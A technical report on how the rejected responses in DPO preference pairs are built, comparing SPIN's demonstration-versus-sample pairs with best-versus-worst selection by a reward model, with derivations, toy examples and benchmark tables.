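# Building the rejected responses in preference data: sampling them from the supervised model or selecting them with a reward model

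## Preference pairs and the two ways to obtain a rejected response

Preference optimisation is a stage in training large language models. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Each prompt in the preference data has two responses, one chosen and one rejected, and training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

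One way to obtain a rejected response is to take a single answer from the model and treat it as worse because the chosen answer comes from a person or a stronger model. Another is to take several answers from the model, score them with a second model that predicts human preference, and reject the one with the lowest score. The model in training commonly writes the rejected answer in both methods, but they differ in why that answer counts as worse, what the model learns, and how training can go wrong.

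### Supervised fine-tuning

A language model gives a probability to every possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. It builds an answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In preference optimisation, this distribution over answers is called the policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$.

A model fresh from pretraining merely continues text. To make it answer questions, a developer collects prompts with good answers, the demonstrations, and adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ until those answers become more probable. The loss to minimise is the average negative log-probability of the demonstrations:

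$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

Supervised fine-tuning produces the supervised model, or SFT model. Lambert (2026) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it uses the same loss as pretraining on different data, with the prompt masked so that the model learns to write replies and not user questions.

The supervised fine-tuning loss is lowest when the model's distribution of answers matches that of the demonstrations, but in practice a gap remains between the two. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, found that a supervised model still wrote worse answers than those in its training examples, and that further epochs of the same training improved it by less than one per cent.

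Supervised fine-tuning has no explicit bad examples. It lowers the probability of an unwanted answer only indirectly, because probabilities must sum to one. A preference pair adds a bad example by giving a prompt $x$ both a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. Pairs can also take less work to label. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) notes that people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one.

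### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Human comparisons take time and money, so developers train a reward model to predict them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into a single number, the score $r(x, y)$.

That number has no natural unit. The Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons, gives it a meaning by turning two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one answer to the other:

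$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% probability, and one that scores 3 points higher has a 95% probability. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so the formula gives no basis for comparing scores across prompts. To fit the model, the developer minimises $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over pairs that people have labelled, which raises the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected answer's.

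### The DPO loss

In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model then steers the policy directly. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen model, normally a copy of the supervised model, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Without this penalty, the policy could drift towards answers unlike any the reward model was trained on, where its scores are unreliable.

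Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same objective without the reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the objective, in which the best policy is the reference model reweighted by reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. Let $\rho^*(x,y)$ stand for the ratio of an answer's probability under $\pi^*$ to its probability under the reference model. Solving the equation for the reward then gives

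$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$ turns the ratio into $\rho_\theta$, and taking the negative log-probability of the observed preferences yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_c) - \beta \log \rho_\theta(x,y_r)\big)\right]$$

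The ratio for the chosen answer measures how much more probable that answer has become since training began. The logarithm of this ratio, multiplied by $\beta$, is called the answer's implicit reward because it serves as a reward score without a separate reward model. The rejected answer's implicit reward is computed in the same way from the other ratio. Subtracting it from the chosen answer's implicit reward gives a margin, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a preference probability. The loss falls as this probability approaches one.

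For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 6, the implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.6. The margin is then 1, the preference probability is 73%, and the loss is about 0.31. With a larger $\beta$, the policy reaches the same margin after a smaller shift in probabilities, so it stays closer to the reference model.

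The gradient of the loss shows what a single training step does:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\, w \left(g_c - g_r\right)\right], \qquad w = \sigma\left(\hat r(x,y_r) - \hat r(x,y_c)\right)$$

where $g_c$ and $g_r$ are the gradients of the policy's log-probability for the chosen and the rejected answer, and $\hat r$ is the implicit reward. The first term in the brackets is the push that supervised fine-tuning would give the chosen answer. The second is the same push with its sign reversed, applied to the rejected answer. The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1, and Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his online course, labels it "how wrong": it approaches 1 when the implicit rewards put the pair in the wrong order and 0 once they separate the pair clearly. It has a practical use too. When Rafailov and colleagues left the weight out, the language model could degenerate.

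At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and both implicit rewards equal 0. Every pair therefore has the weight $\sigma(0) = 1/2$ and a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. A pair whose rejected answer is nonsense starts with the same weight as a pair whose rejected answer is nearly as good as the chosen one, or better. The loss has no input for the size of the difference in quality or the reason for the ranking, so the developer has to account for both when building the pairs.

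### One prompt through both procedures

Chen and colleagues give an example pair for the simpler construction. The prompt asks for the most popular form of transport among commuters in Southampton. The demonstration includes a disclaimer that current data is unavailable, then lists buses as historically the most popular and mentions trains and taxis. The supervised model's response to the same prompt is that 55% of commuters drive, 23% use public transport, 12% cycle and 10% walk. Chen and colleagues suspect that these figures are made up.

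In procedure (a), the demonstration becomes the chosen response and the model's single sample becomes the rejected one. No person or scoring model compares the two. The result is a source-labelled pair, in which each answer's label depends only on where it came from. This method assumes that demonstrations are better than the model's own answers, which seems right for the Southampton prompt but need not hold for every prompt. The demonstrations need not be human either. Chen and colleagues refer to human responses in their theory, but their experiments use UltraChat200k, a dataset of dialogues produced with OpenAI's models.

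Procedure (b) sets the demonstration aside. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, drew five answers per prompt from the supervised model at a sampling temperature of 0.8, a setting that leaves enough randomness for the five to differ. They scored the answers with a publicly available reward model, PairRM, then took the highest scorer as the chosen response and the lowest as the rejected one. For the Southampton prompt, the five answers and their scores might look like this (the scores and all but the first answer are invented for illustration):

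- the percentages given above: −1.1
- an admission of uncertainty, then buses: 1.9
- buses and trains, with no caveat: 0.8
- "mostly by car", and nothing more: 0.3
- a paragraph on the port that never answers the question: −0.6

The second answer becomes the chosen response and the first the rejected one, which makes a score-labelled pair. Their scores differ by 3, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the reward model predicts a 95% chance that a judge would prefer the second answer. DPO discards this probability and keeps only the order.

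Both pairs have the same rejected text, but procedure (a) rejects it because the supervised model wrote it, while procedure (b) rejects it because the reward model scored it lower. If the reward model had favored confident statistics, procedure (b) would have made the response with the invented percentages the *chosen* one, which cannot happen in procedure (a). If the model's one sample had been better than the demonstration, procedure (a) would still have rejected it. Comparing the two procedures also means comparing different chosen responses, since the one in (a) comes from outside the model and the one in (b) is something the model could already write.

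DPO removes the reward model from the optimisation, but it still needs labelled preference pairs, and a reward model can label them in place of people.

### Who wrote it, what labels it, and whether training renews it

In reinforcement learning, on-policy data come from the exact current state of the model. Lambert explains that work on preference optimisation uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include samples from the same version of the model, such as the supervised checkpoint before any preference training. In this report, on-policy data are sampled from the model in training or a very recent copy, and off-policy data come from an older or different model.

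By this definition, the rejected answer in each Southampton pair is on-policy when training begins. Treating "on-policy data" and "reward-model data" as mutually exclusive confuses three separate questions: which model wrote the rejected answer, what labels it as worse, and whether it is regenerated during training.

Rafailov and colleagues varied both where the responses came from and how they were labelled. In their outline of DPO, they sample both answers from the reference model and have people label them. For summaries of Reddit posts, they reused human judgements on samples from a different but similarly trained supervised model. For dialogue, the answers came from an unknown large model. In a test on film reviews, they used a sentiment classifier to determine which continuation was more positive, so the first DPO paper already included pairs labelled by score.

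Developers can also label off-policy responses as chosen or rejected according to which model wrote them. According to Lambert, the developers of two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, took their chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and their rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B. The rejected response counts as worse because a weaker model wrote it, and the model being trained wrote neither response.

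Renewing the stored answers matters because the policy changes at every training step. Samples from the supervised model are on-policy at the first step and slightly less so at each later one, which is why Meng and colleagues call their single-pass data closer to on-policy rather than fully on-policy. A developer can make the data on-policy again by training in rounds, sampling new answers and building new pairs for each one.

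SPIN and iterative DPO both do this. SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), by Chen and colleagues, repeats procedure (a) with fresh samples in each round. Iterative DPO, in the form discussed here, repeats procedure (b) with the updated model. In contrast, datasets such as UltraFeedback are fixed. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 rated answers from various other models, and the widely used paired version contains about 62,000 pairs.

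| Method | Which model wrote the rejected answer? | What labels it as worse? | Does training renew it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | The policy, as it stood at the start of the round | Its source: the chosen answer is a demonstration | Yes, every round |
| Best-versus-worst selection in a single pass | The supervised model | The score of a reward model | No |
| Iterative DPO | The policy, as it stood at the start of the round | The score of a reward model or judge model | Yes, every round |
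| Fixed dataset (UltraFeedback) | Various other models | Ratings by GPT-4 | No |

The rejected responses in SPIN and iterative DPO differ only in the label column. Single-pass selection and UltraFeedback both use a score but differ in the author column. An experiment that compares SPIN with training on UltraFeedback changes all three columns at once, so it cannot show which of them mattered.

### The benchmarks

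The experiments repeatedly use two measures, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate and its length-controlled version. AlpacaEval 2 gives a model 805 instructions and has GPT-4 Turbo compare each answer with a baseline answer, also from GPT-4 Turbo, to produce the win rate. Because the judge favours long answers, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate the effect of length by regression and remove it. The length-controlled win rate has a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a ranking by human votes, compared with 0.94 without the correction.

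The version of the Open LLM Leaderboard that Chen and colleagues used averages a model's scores on six fixed tests of common-sense reasoning, general knowledge, truthfulness and mathematics. It therefore measures correct answers more than the qualities a reader might prefer in a reply. Its results are now in Hugging Face's *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* and are still useful for comparing training methods on the same starting model.

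## What each kind of pair makes the model aim for

The DPO loss treats source-labelled and score-labelled pairs identically, so any difference in what a model learns from them must come from how often each answer appears as the chosen response and how often as the rejected one. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) derived a formula that uses those frequencies to give the policy that minimises the loss. The formula shows, before training, which policy a set of pairs will push a model towards.

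### The policy that minimises the loss

Take a single prompt. Let $p_c(y)$ be the probability that the chosen response is $y$, and $p_r(y)$ the probability that the rejected response is $y$. Pan and colleagues assume that each pair combines two independent draws, one from each distribution. Their Theorem 4.3 states that the DPO loss is then lowest for

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_c(y)}{p_r(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

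The formula raises the ratio of each answer's two frequencies to the power $1/\beta$, multiplies the answer's reference probability by the result, and then rescales the products so that they sum to one. A smaller $\beta$ means a higher power and a larger move away from the reference model.

Pan and colleagues prove this with a functional derivative. A more elementary proof, along the lines that Chen and colleagues follow for SPIN, compares the two orders in which a pair can occur. Take two answers $a$ and $b$. The data contain $a$ as chosen and $b$ as rejected with probability $N_{ab} = p_c(a)\,p_r(b)$, and the reverse with probability $N_{ba} = p_c(b)\,p_r(a)$. If $t$ is the implicit reward of $a$ minus that of $b$, the two orders together contribute

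$$-N_{ab}\log\sigma(t) - N_{ba}\log\sigma(-t)$$

to the loss. The first term falls as $t$ grows and the second rises. The derivative is $-N_{ab}\,\sigma(-t) + N_{ba}\,\sigma(t)$, which is zero when $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t)$ equals $N_{ab}/N_{ba}$. Since $\sigma(t)/\sigma(-t) = e^t$, the best value of $t$ is

$$t = \log\frac{N_{ab}}{N_{ba}} = \log\frac{p_c(a)}{p_r(a)} - \log\frac{p_c(b)}{p_r(b)}$$

If $a$ is the chosen answer in four out of five pairs that contain both answers, the best $t$ is $\log 4$, which gives the policy a preference probability of 80%. At the optimum, the preference probability equals the fraction of those pairs in which $a$ is chosen.

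One policy must also achieve this for every pair at once, which is possible because the right-hand side is the difference between a term that depends only on $a$ and the same term for $b$. Setting the implicit reward of every answer to $\log(p_c/p_r)$ plus a constant therefore satisfies all the pairs. The implicit reward is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives the theorem. The proof needs independence at this last stage because $N_{ab}/N_{ba}$ might not otherwise split into a part for $a$ and a part for $b$.

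The proof doesn't require the Bradley–Terry formula to describe anyone's preferences. Pan and colleagues also show that the same policy solves the RLHF objective with $\log(p_c/p_r)$ as the reward. Choosing how to build the pairs therefore amounts to choosing a reward function, even if the developer doesn't have one in mind. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) similarly treats DPO as the logistic-regression case of a wider family of losses that estimate such a ratio.

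### Demonstrations against the model's own samples

In procedure (a), the chosen answers follow the demonstrators' distribution, $p_{\text{demo}}$, and the rejected ones follow the reference model, because the model that wrote them is also the frozen copy in the loss. Substituting both into the formula gives

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{p_{\text{demo}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

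This is Theorem 5.4 of Chen and colleagues, who write $\lambda$ for $\beta$ and use the previous round's model as the reference. At $\beta = 1$ the reference model cancels and the target is the demonstrators' distribution. Supervised fine-tuning has the same target, so at this setting the rejected answers change only how the model reaches it.

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers. A is the best, B is mediocre and C is poor. The supervised model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, while the demonstrators write them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05. A is chosen and B rejected in $0.7 \times 0.5 = 35\%$ of pairs, and the reverse happens in $0.25 \times 0.2 = 5\%$, a ratio of 7 to 1. At $\beta = 1$, training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of A against B by seven, from 0.4 to 2.8, which are the demonstrators' odds.

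Even at this optimum, the loss is well above zero. No policy can predict every label, because the same answer often appears on both sides and B sometimes beats A. Chen and colleagues prove that the minimum is $\log 2$ minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between pairs in their actual order and pairs in reverse. In the example, the loss starts at 0.69 and can fall only to about 0.44. If the model already wrote like the demonstrators, the two orders would be equally common, the minimum would be 0.69, and training would not change the model at any $\beta$.

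With $\beta = 0.5$ the formula becomes $p_{\text{demo}}^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the target is about 0.95 for A, 0.05 for B and 0.003 for C, which overshoots the demonstrators. Dividing by the reference probability lowers the target probability of answers that are common in the supervised model, beyond what matching the demonstrators requires. At $\beta = 0.1$, all but about one part in a hundred million of the target probability goes to A. At $\beta = 5$ the target is roughly 0.28, 0.48 and 0.23, close to the starting point. Chen and colleagues used 0.1 for the first three rounds of SPIN and 5.0 for the last, reasoning that a larger value keeps training stable as the model approaches the demonstrators.

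### The best of several samples against a random or the worst one

Procedure (b) takes both distributions from the supervised model and reshapes them with the reward model's ranking. Suppose the reward model ranks A, B and C correctly and the developer draws batches of two. The better of two draws is A if at least one of them is A, which has probability $1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$. It is C only if both draws are C, which has probability $0.3^2 = 0.09$, and B has the remaining 0.55. The rejected answer comes from a separate batch, to satisfy the theorem's assumption.

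If the rejected answer is a random sample, it is drawn from the reference model, whose probabilities cancel at $\beta = 1$ as they did for demonstrations. The target is then the best-of-two distribution, which gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.36, 0.55 and 0.09. The mediocre answer B becomes slightly more probable than before because it wins against C more often than it loses to A.

If the rejected answer is instead the worse of two draws, it is A with probability 0.04, B with 0.45 and C with 0.51. The factors are then 9 for A, about 1.2 for B and about 0.18 for C. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these factors and rescaling gives about 0.73, 0.25 and 0.02. B's factor is above one, yet its probability halves, since A's factor is so much larger. (The resemblance to the demonstrators' distribution is an accident of the numbers.)

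Real prompts have a vast number of possible answers, each very improbable, and for these the factors take a simple form. Let $F$ be the share of the supervised model's own samples that an answer outscores. With independent batches of $n$ and $\beta = 1$,

$$\text{best against random: } nF^{\,n-1} \qquad\qquad \text{best against worst: } \left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{n-1}$$

The factor for best against random is at most $n$, while the factor for best against worst has no upper limit. With batches of five, an answer that outscores 90% of the model's samples has a factor of about 3.3 for best against random and 6,561 for best against worst. Both expressions depend only on the answer's rank among the model's own samples.

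Pan and colleagues conclude from their theorem that the rejected answers matter less than the chosen ones, because two rejected distributions that differ only where chosen answers are rare produce similar ratios where chosen answers are common. That is correct, but the worst of a batch and a random sample also differ where chosen answers are common. In the example, moving from one to the other cuts A's rejected frequency from 0.2 to 0.04 and doubles its target. Experiments would be needed to show whether trained models are as sensitive to this change.

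The target depends on the accuracy of the ranking. If the reward model wrongly ranks B above A, the draw it ranks higher of two is B with probability 0.75 and A with 0.16, while the lower is B with 0.25 and A with 0.24. Training on best-against-worst pairs then aims for probabilities of about 0.08 for A, 0.89 for B and 0.03 for C. A, the best answer, becomes less than half as probable as it was in the supervised model, and the error can't be detected from the training data.

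| Pairs | $\beta$ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the supervised model) | – | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Demonstration against own sample | 1 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Demonstration against own sample | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.003 |
| Best of two against random | 1 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Best of two against worst of two | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| The same, with B wrongly ranked above A | 1 | 0.08 | 0.89 | 0.03 |

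### A good answer that no demonstrator writes

A faulty reward model can't affect source-labelled pairs, but they have another weakness. Suppose that when the supervised model expresses the content of A, it uses the demonstrators' style half the time and its own style the other half, perhaps with a different opening phrase or a bulleted layout. If we call the second version A′, the supervised model now has probabilities of 0.1 for A, 0.1 for A′, 0.5 for B and 0.3 for C. The demonstrators never write A′, so their probabilities are 0.7, 0, 0.25 and 0.05.

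A′ appears as the rejected response in a tenth of all pairs and never as the chosen one. Its ratio $p_c/p_r$ is therefore zero, so the target gives it no probability at any $\beta$, even though it is as good as the best answer. The poor answer C keeps 5% at $\beta = 1$ because demonstrators occasionally write it.

With best-against-worst selection, a reward model that scores only content would give A and A′ the same score. If the developer breaks ties at random, both have the same factor of 9 as before, and each ends at about 0.37. Score labels preserve the model's own way of phrasing good content, as long as the reward model doesn't penalize the style.

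The difference comes from the implied rewards. For source-labelled pairs, the reward is $\log(p_{\text{demo}}/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which is the best possible statistic for guessing whether a demonstrator or the model wrote an answer. It depends on every difference between their answers, not just quality. How much harm this does depends on how often the model's sample is as good as the demonstration.

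### Working backwards from a target

The target depends on the pairs only through the ratio, so very different sets of pairs can lead to the same policy. Won, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Information*, solved the relation for the rejected distribution. They assume that the chosen answers come from the reference model, which is roughly true when developers have already fine-tuned that model on them. To reach a desired policy $\pi^*$, the rejected answers should then follow

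$$p_r(y) \propto \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

In the three-answer example, a developer with no demonstrations to use as chosen responses could still aim for probabilities of 0.7, 0.25 and 0.05 for A, B and C at $\beta = 1$. The chosen answers would be samples from the supervised model, and the rejected ones would have to be A 2% of the time, B 35% and C 63%. By this formula, the best rejected answers are those that the reference model writes too often compared with the target. Some advice on building pairs favours the widest possible gap in quality and some favours small, precise differences, but the formula supports neither as a general rule.

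Won and colleagues tested the result on artificial policies over a fixed set of classes. They drew the reference policy at random, made a target by sharpening or flattening it, and sampled rejected classes from the distribution that the formula prescribes. DPO converged to the target, while four other preference losses, including SimPO, matched it less closely on the same data. The test confirms the mathematics in a setting where every assumption holds. The draws were independent, there were few enough classes for each to appear among both the chosen and the rejected samples, and training could run until it converged.

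### Where the assumptions fail

Selection with a reward model normally takes the best and the worst answer from the *same* batch, so the two are not independent. If a batch contains A and B and the reward model scores A higher, A is always chosen and B always rejected, so $N_{ba} = 0$. The second term in the proof then vanishes, and $t$ can grow without limit. The loss keeps falling towards zero as the gap in implicit reward grows, so there is no finite optimum. In the limit, whatever the value of $\beta$, the policy puts all its probability on the top-ranked answer, which is A if the ranking is right and B if it is wrong. The figures of 0.73 and 0.08 above show the direction of this effect, but the effect is stronger in the usual form of procedure (b).

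The loss doesn't determine whether the gap between the two answers should widen by raising the chosen one's probability or lowering the rejected one's. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that a policy can minimise the loss by driving the rejected answer's probability to zero, regardless of the probability of the chosen one.

Labels that sometimes disagree would restore a finite optimum. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses pairs in which both answers come from one distribution and a judge prefers $a$ to $b$ with some probability $P_{ab}$. The pair's frequency cancels out of $N_{ab}/N_{ba}$, leaving $P_{ab}/P_{ba}$. If those probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the logarithm of this ratio is the difference between two rewards, and the target is the usual $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, whichever distribution supplied the answers. If they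 don't, the optimum generally has no closed form and depends on the sampling. It is then defined only by the condition that each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over the answers it is paired with, equals its win rate in the data.

The reward model's 95% preference in the Southampton example could serve as such a probability. If a developer reversed the label in 5% of cases, the loss would have a finite minimum.

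In theory, source-labelled pairs have a finite optimum because the demonstrator and the model can both produce the same answer. This almost never happens in an actual dataset, where each prompt has one demonstration and one or a few samples, and two long answers are rarely identical. Each pair therefore occurs in only one order, so the loss on the stored data has no finite minimum here either. Theorem 5.4 describes a hypothetical dataset with unlimited samples for every prompt. It also requires that some setting of the model's parameters can produce the target distribution, which nobody can check for a large language model.

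Training stops long before the model reaches any of these limits. Pan and colleagues ran DPO for two epochs at $\beta = 0.1$ with a peak learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-7}$. At that $\beta$, the formula raises the ratio to the tenth power, so a model that reached the limit would have almost no variety in its answers.

SPIN's results give indirect evidence of the same shortfall. If all rounds reached the optimum in Theorem 5.4, each would multiply the remaining gap $\log(p_{\text{demo}}/\pi_\theta)$ by $1 - 1/\beta$, apart from a constant, so the gap would shrink only if $\beta$ were above 0.5. At 0.5, a second round would undo the first and return the supervised model. At 0.1, each round would reverse the gap's sign and make it nine times as large. Chen and colleagues saw average benchmark scores rise in all four rounds, three of them at $\beta = 0.1$, which is hard to explain unless each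 round moved only part of the way to the optimum.

Training for more epochs in the first round brought only modest gains after the second epoch and never matched the result of a second round. A likely reason is that the weight $w$ in the DPO gradient has by then fallen close to zero for the stored pairs, so the policy largely stops changing.

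## Using the supervised model's own answer as the rejected response

SPIN builds source-labelled pairs in rounds, sampling new responses from the model each time. Chen and colleagues designed it for models that no longer improve with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. It needs no data beyond the supervised dataset.

### The procedure

One round has five steps:

1. Take prompts from the supervised dataset, each with its demonstration.
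2. Sample one answer to each prompt from the current model, $\pi_t$.
3. Store the demonstration as the chosen response and the sample as the rejected one.
4. Freeze a copy of $\pi_t$ as the reference model and train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss.
5. Use the trained policy as $\pi_{t+1}$, which writes the rejected answers for the next round and becomes its reference model.

The fifth step distinguishes SPIN from a single DPO run on the same pairs. Ordinary DPO keeps the supervised model as the reference throughout, so $\beta$ restrains the policy's total movement away from that model. SPIN replaces the reference after every round, so $\beta$ restrains only the movement within a round, and the policy can move much further over several rounds.

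On the Southampton prompt, the supervised model answered with percentages. After one round of retraining, the model's answer opens with a disclaimer about missing statistics, as the demonstration does, then names public transport and gives no figures. On a similar prompt, about economic growth in the English town of Horsham, the demonstration consists of a disclaimer and advice on where to look. The model picks up the disclaimer in the first round and keeps it, but by the third round it adds a growth forecast of 2.3% a year, credited to a 2019 report by the accounting firm PwC. The disclaimer distinguishes demonstrations from early samples, so the model learns it quickly from the pairs, but labelling responses by source doesn't check whether the forecast exists.

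### Two players, one model

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game. The main player gives each answer a score $f(x,y)$, aiming for high scores on demonstrations and low scores on the model's samples. The opponent writes answers meant to score highly. Generative adversarial networks, an older method, apply the same principle with two separate networks. In SPIN, both players are the same language model at different rounds.

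The main player's task is to make $f(x,y_c) - f(x,y_r)$ large on average. Maximising this difference directly has no end, because a sample's score can fall for ever, so Chen and colleagues apply the logistic loss $-\log\sigma$, which flattens out as the difference grows. The opponent then needs the policy with the highest expected score, minus a penalty for leaving the previous model:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[f(x,y)\right] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t\right)$$

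This is the RLHF objective with $f$ in place of the reward, and its solution is again $\pi \propto \pi_t\, e^{f/\beta}$. The derivation restricts the main player to scores of the form $f = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_t)$. Substituting this into the solution gives $\pi_\theta$, so training the main player also produces the next opponent. The resulting loss is the DPO loss with $\pi_t$ as the reference model. The data includes the opponent's samples because the main player has to learn what the opponent generates.

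### When training stops

Theorem 5.2 of Chen and colleagues describes where this process can stop. It applies to any convex, decreasing loss $\ell$ with a negative slope at zero, and assumes that some setting of the model's parameters reproduces the demonstrators' distribution.

Suppose first that the model already matches the demonstrators, so that the two orders of any pair are equally common. If a policy has margin $t$ on one order, it has margin $-t$ on the other. Since $\ell$ is convex, the average of $\ell(t)$ and $\ell(-t)$ is at least $\ell(0)$. The current model has a margin of zero on every pair, so no other policy has a lower loss. This half of the theorem holds for every $\beta$.

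Now suppose the model's distribution differs from the demonstrators'. The proof compares the current model's loss with the loss of a policy equal to the demonstrators' distribution. At $\beta = 0$ the two losses are equal. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the second loss initially falls, at a rate proportional to the sum of the KL divergences between the two distributions in each direction. So for a small enough $\beta$, the current model does not minimize the loss, and training changes it. The proof needs a small $\beta$ because it tests only one alternative, a jump all the way to the demonstrators' distribution. With the logistic loss and a model flexible enough to reach the target in Theorem 5.4, this condition is unnecessary, because that target differs from the current model at every $\beta$ until the model matches the demonstrators' distribution.

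The theorem doesn't give a rate of convergence or rule out overshooting. It does imply, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, that once the model writes like the demonstrators, training with this loss can't improve it further.

### The original experiment

Chen and colleagues started from zephyr-7b-sft-full, a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on UltraChat200k. They drew 50,000 prompts at random from the same dataset, so the demonstrations weren't new to the model, and kept only the first exchange of each dialogue. From the second round onwards, they added the previous round's pairs to the new ones, for a total of 100,000. Each round lasted two epochs.

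Theorem 5.2 assumes that all the rejected answers come from the current model, but because the old pairs were kept, half of those in the later rounds came from a model one round out of date. Training on these older answers would change even a model that already matched the demonstrators perfectly.

The table shows the settings and scores by round. MT-Bench has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 grades a model's replies from 1 to 10. GSM8K contains school-level maths problems, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

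| Round | Pairs | $\beta$ | Peak learning rate | Leaderboard average | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | – | – | – | 58.14 | 26.76 | 43.73 | 5.94 |
| 1 | 50,000 | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 60.80 | 35.10 | 49.18 | 6.46 |
| 2 | 100,000 | 0.1 | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 62.12 | 35.78 | 55.17 | 6.65 |
| 3 | 100,000 | 0.1 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 62.97 | 38.06 | 54.91 | 6.78 |
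| 4 | 100,000 | 5.0 | $1\times10^{-7}$ | 63.16 | 38.97 | 54.90 | – |

The leaderboard average rose by 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second, 0.85 in the third and 0.19 in the fourth. GSM8K and TruthfulQA account for 3.9 of the 5.0 points gained. Scores fell slightly overall on two of the other four tests, from 60.92 to 59.99 on MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and from 74.19 to 73.72 on Winogrande, which tests common sense.

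Chen and colleagues take the shrinking gains as a sign that the model was approaching its limit. However, they cut the learning rate to a fifth of its earlier value starting in the third round and raised $\beta$ fiftyfold in the fourth. Both changes would make the later gains smaller even if the model could still improve a lot.

SPIN trained a 7-billion-parameter model to match UltraChat demonstrations generated by OpenAI's stronger models, although the paper presents the method as self-improvement without help from a stronger model. SPIN did remove the need for new labels from such a model. Its scores are close to those of DPO trained on UltraFeedback, which also relied on an OpenAI model, GPT-4, for its ratings.

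### What happens in later rounds

In *SPACE*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran SPIN for five rounds and did not see the steady rise found in the first experiment. They also used 50,000 UltraChat prompts, but tested two starting points, the supervised Zephyr model and the base Mistral-7B, which had no supervised fine-tuning. They averaged scores over ten tests, including GSM8K, TruthfulQA and IFEval, which checks whether an answer obeys instructions about its form, such as a word limit. The table below also includes SPACE, the method they propose instead of SPIN.

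| Method and starting model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE, Mistral-7B | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |
| SPIN, supervised Zephyr | 44.88 | 46.69 | 47.53 | 48.25 | 47.78 | 47.26 |
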